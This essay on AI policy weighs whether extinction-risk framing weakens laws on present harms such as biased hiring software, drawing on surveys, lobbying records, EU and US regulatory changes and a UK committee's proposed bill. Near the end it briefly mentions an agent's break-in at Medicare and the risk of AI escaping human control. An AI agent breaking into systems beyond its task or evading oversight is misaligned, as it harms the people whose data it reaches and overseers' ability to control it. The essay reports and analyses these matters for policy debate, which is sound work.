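| Rating of immediate harms | Effect of extinction headlines when first measured | Effect in the June 2024 repeat |
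|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5 percent level, about three of 69 tests would come out positive by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they adjusted for this. After the adjustment, only the rise of 0.18 is statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, which would support the critics, narrowly misses significance (an adjusted P value of 0.051, against a limit of 0.05), and the larger repeat in June didn't reproduce it.

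This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias. It provides little evidence about the effect of years of such headlines, and even less about legislators. Unlike survey participants, who can rate every danger as serious, a minister with time for one AI bill has to choose among them. Hoes is suitably cautious in the University of Zurich's *fear of ki risks*, claiming only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

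Another trial suggests that the risk of extinction motivates the public less than other AI harms do. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms and measured how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives scores of 100 for environmental harm, 58 for job losses, 38 for damage to relationships and 14 for human extinction, the lowest. The index probably sets the top harm at 100 and scales the others to it, in which case 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of readers would act. By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

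Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* after testing messages on 1,063 people. They suggest people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction to their own lives. Neither project tested whether reading about extinction makes people less willing to act on jobs or bias, so neither can settle the dispute about distraction.

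Politicians may react differently from the public. According to the forum post, a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used extinction risk to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. If extinction arguments work better on legislators than on voters, surveys of voters will not detect the most important distraction, that of legislators from present harms.

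The best evidence that the framing can narrow a law also comes from Britain. The government promised a bill on frontier models and described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". A witness told a parliamentary committee that such a bill would do little about existing systems such as ChatGPT. The government never introduced the bill, so no protection disappeared. But the focus on future models gave ministers who wanted faster AI adoption a respectable reason not to regulate current ones.

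### Do companies use safety talk to avoid regulation?

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) makes the most careful case that the catastrophic framing weakens protection against present harms. It builds on legal scholar Tim Wu's study of how file-sharing programs weakened copyright law. A company can reduce the burden of regulation by designing its technology so that an existing law doesn't apply, or by influencing what future laws require.

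Synthetic data is one way to design around the law. A company can generate artificial records that resemble real people's, train on them, and argue that it needs nobody's consent. The company can present this as a privacy measure, and it may well protect privacy, but it can also take the training outside privacy law.

Safety research can influence future laws. Leading developers have promised in published policies to strengthen safeguards if tests show that a model has become dangerously capable. These promises make sense only if the tests are reliable. Yet when governments considered binding rules, OpenAI and Anthropic called the science of testing "nascent". In 2024, Amodei wrote about SB 1047 that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

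Yew and Judge think these two positions reinforce each other. Because the science is immature, companies and governments pay for more research. That research makes the companies' voluntary tests look more rigorous, so binding law seems less urgent. Yew and Judge don't claim that the tests are useless or that the companies are necessarily insincere.

The two positions are in tension, but a company can honestly hold both. A developer may rely on an imperfect test that it can replace next month and still object to a statute that would require the same test for years. If the science improves and the company still gives legislators the same answer, that counts against it.

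Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decision-making, argues that AI executives' talk of enormous future dangers makes discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and suggests that only the companies can control their creations. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) contrasts this approach with that of cigarette makers, who decided in 1953 to answer evidence about smoking by asking for more research.

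Kayser-Bril's main example is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In September 2023 she repeated the extinction statement in a speech and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, Kayser-Bril writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. This sequence is suggestive but doesn't show that the extinction statement changed her mind. The Act that passed in 2024 also kept its duties for hiring and credit software and added binding duties for systemic risk. Kayser-Bril thinks a secret plan is unlikely and supposes that executives noticed what worked.

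He is also too quick to say that AI companies have abandoned the tobacco strategy. Calling the science nascent is a way of asking for more research, and companies have asked for it on catastrophic risk too.

Companies have used the language of fairness in the same way. Yew and Judge cite Rodrigo Ochigame, who argued in 2019 that technology companies had promoted "ethical AI" to keep rules voluntary. For example, a debate about whether police should use face recognition at all could become one about making it less biased. The critics are therefore objecting to voluntary rules, whatever danger those rules address.

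Developers can reply that they have asked for binding law. OpenAI wants SB 53 to cover models in testing, Anthropic has drafted a federal bill under which a judge could suspend its models, and both told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches. A company that only wanted to escape regulation would be unlikely to do this.

The reply is good, but it leaves two doubts. First, a developer may support one binding law to escape a stricter one, and Anthropic's draft would override some state laws. Second, the requests concern dangerous models and runaway agents, so a company could sincerely want rules on biological weapons and still fight every rule on biased hiring software.

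The developers also don't all want the same thing. The forum post describes a $125 million political fund aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and a $20 million donation from Anthropic to a group that opposes the fund.

### What happened to the older protections

The EU's recent record looks most like displacement. The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law known as the Omnibus took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. But the Commission's enforcement powers over systemic risk began on time. Job applicants must wait another 16 months for the Act's protection, although the GDPR and equality law still apply.

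The Commission justified the delay by arguing that the technical standards companies needed were late and that the rules would burden European business, not that catastrophe mattered more. The systemic-risk duties affect only a few companies, which have had a code of practice to follow since 2025. The Omnibus also addressed a present harm by banning AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

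The US federal government retreated on both present harms and catastrophic risk. Biden's 2023 executive order included instructions on preventing discrimination and the reporting duty for frontier developers, and Trump revoked the whole order. In April 2025 he told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases the lowest priority. He reasoned that the doctrine conflicts with merit and equal treatment, which had nothing to do with extinction risk. Job applicants can still bring such cases themselves.

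In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad state law against discrimination by AI systems. It required developers and the organisations using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. Businesses complained about the cost, and in August 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to the end of June 2026. Neither the law nor the complaints concerned frontier models.

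### Executive Order 14365

Trump then turned against state AI laws in general. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 told federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" ones. The order told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws, and other agencies to consider doing the same with their grants. Trump's advisers said they would spare laws on child safety, but made no such promise about fairness laws. The order criticised Colorado's fairness law by name, claiming that it might force models to give false answers.

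An executive order can't preempt state law by itself. That requires an act of Congress or a federal rule that Congress has authorised. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, immediately made this point, Lau and colleagues report. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia also objected, and by June the preemption effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

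The administration justified its order by citing a patchwork of state rules and competition with China. Technology companies gave similar reasons when they lobbied Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). The order threatened laws like SB 53 as much as laws like Colorado's, so it's hard to blame the order on people who worry about extinction.

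### Safety rules as the price of preemption

A June 2026 draft bill from Obernolte and Trahan, who introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month, provides better evidence for the critics. For three years, it would have banned states from regulating how companies build AI systems. In exchange, large frontier developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, and would have faced fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Broadband Breakfast reports that the ban and the audits would both have expired after that period unless Congress renewed them.

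States would have kept their power over how people use AI, so a ban on discriminatory hiring software would probably have survived. The freeze would have hit the frontier statutes in California, New York and Illinois more directly. But some laws against present harms, such as Colorado's, also bind developers. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions and consumer advocates opposed the plan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group also objected, arguing that the plan did too little about advanced AI.

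The Senate had rejected an earlier preemption proposal, which offered no comparable safety rules, by 99 votes to 1. Adding duties on catastrophic risk made preemption more acceptable to at least one Democratic sponsor. The catastrophic framing could most plausibly weaken other protections this way, because a legislator who cares mainly about extinction might accept preemption in exchange for those duties. Congress has not made that trade so far. Tech Times reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will control the chamber from January.

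### Framing or deregulation?

If laws on catastrophic risk displaced laws on present harms, governments that adopted the first kind should have cut back the second.

| Government | Present harms | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Postponed high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028 | Began enforcement on time in August 2026 |
| US federal government | Cut back disparate impact enforcement in 2025 | Revoked the reporting duty in 2025 |
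| California | Tightened rules on automated hiring in October 2025 | Put SB 53 into force in January 2026 |
| Illinois | Banned discriminatory use of AI in employment from January 2026 | Passed SB 315 in July 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Has no AI statute | Has no AI statute |

Only the EU fits the critics' prediction. California, Illinois and Connecticut strengthened protection against both present and catastrophic harms. In 2026, Connecticut passed safeguards for AI in employment and protection for whistleblowers. California's SB 53 overrides only local rules adopted since 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

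A few governments are too small a sample to prove much, and a state's politics may explain why it passed both kinds of law. Still, deregulation explains the retreats better than the catastrophic framing does. Governments that wanted fewer burdens on business cut or delayed rules that were expensive or unpopular with industry, and they gave economic reasons. Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights* reports that witnesses before Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights likewise blamed Britain's weak protection on a "deregulatory" approach.

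### Slow catastrophes

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether catastrophic risk and present harms are separate subjects. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, which Hoes and Gilardi cite, she distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and insecure computers gradually weaken society until it can't survive a shock it would once have withstood.

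Suppose years of faked videos have made people distrust official warnings, and then an engineered virus appears. Many ignore the quarantine, and the outbreak grows too large for hospitals to handle. The faked videos and the virus would each have done less damage alone.

The American frontier statutes would not cover most of this process, because California's definition of catastrophic risk is limited to harm from a single incident. Privacy, consumer and anti-discrimination law would have to deal with the smaller harms as they arose. If Kasirzadeh is right, weakening those laws also raises the risk of catastrophe.

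Her argument is hard to use for setting priorities, because almost any harm could contribute to an eventual collapse, and a plausible scenario doesn't show how much each one matters. The argument most strongly supports protecting what a society needs in an emergency, such as trustworthy public information and secure hospitals. It supports rules on credit scoring less strongly, but those rules don't depend on it, since unfairly refusing someone credit is wrong even if it has no effect on humanity's survival.

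### Tools that work for both

Some legal duties help with both present and catastrophic harms. If the law had required OpenAI to report the Medicare break-in immediately, a privacy regulator could have checked whether the agent had taken patient records, and a safety regulator could have asked why it broke in.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover certain employees who report catastrophic dangers. An engineer who reported that a model rejected older job applicants would face the same risk of losing her job, but she would have to rely on other laws. Legislators could write one rule that protects both kinds of report.

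Bias audits and safety audits overlap only partly. Both kinds of auditor need access to a company's records and independence from the company, so one law could guarantee these for both. But an expert in comparing rejection rates across groups usually can't judge whether a chatbot's advice on growing viruses would work.

Work on catastrophic risks and work on present harms still compete for money, even when they share tools. In February 2026, British regulators told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that a lack of resources was their greatest difficulty, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI. If a government pays for testing AI for weapons risks out of the budget for discrimination cases, enforcement of fairness law will suffer even if the law stays the same.

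### One statute for both

The same cross-party committee, drawn from both houses of Parliament, proposed a single law in September 2026. It had begun with privacy, discrimination and other human rights, but it also heard from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist known for his AI safety work. Its report lists discrimination and privacy violations alongside the risk that AI will escape human control, and cites OpenAI's July incident as evidence, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*.

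The committee concluded that British law applies to AI mainly when somebody uses it, which leaves the responsibility with users instead of developers. Regulators can't test a system before release or stop a dangerous one. These gaps affect hiring software as well as frontier models, and the proposed bill would address both. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* lists its main recommendations:

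- ban some uses, such as subliminal techniques and improper profiling, and also ban the development of very powerful systems that might evade human control;
- require approval before anyone supplies or uses a system that poses a high risk to human rights;
- strengthen data protection law, so that a company can't satisfy it merely by putting a human somewhere in an automated decision;
- make developers of powerful models submit them to the AI Security Institute, which now relies on their cooperation;
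- create one independent body that can test systems, withdraw them from the market and order remedies for individuals.

Parts of this go well beyond the American frontier statutes. A company might need permission to sell risky hiring software in Britain, while California lets a developer release a frontier model without prior approval. Like Sanders' bill, the ban on very powerful systems faces the problem of where the forbidden level begins. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, mentions the bans on subliminal techniques and profiling but not the one on very powerful systems.

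Some doubt that Britain needs a new law or a single regulator. The Information Commissioner's Office told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that a central body might not know enough about how hospitals or law firms use AI. Their objection is stronger against central regulation of AI's uses than of frontier models, because a model's ability to help with a weapon doesn't depend on which industry has bought it. One law could still leave hospitals to the health regulator and give frontier models to a specialist body.

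The government's reply was due by 14 November, but on 17 November Ludlam and colleagues still described it as expected. Even if ministers accept the proposal, a single statute would not guarantee equal treatment of present harms and catastrophic risks. The EU's AI Act covers both hiring software and systemic risk, but legislators postponed the rules on hiring software while the rules on systemic risk went ahead.
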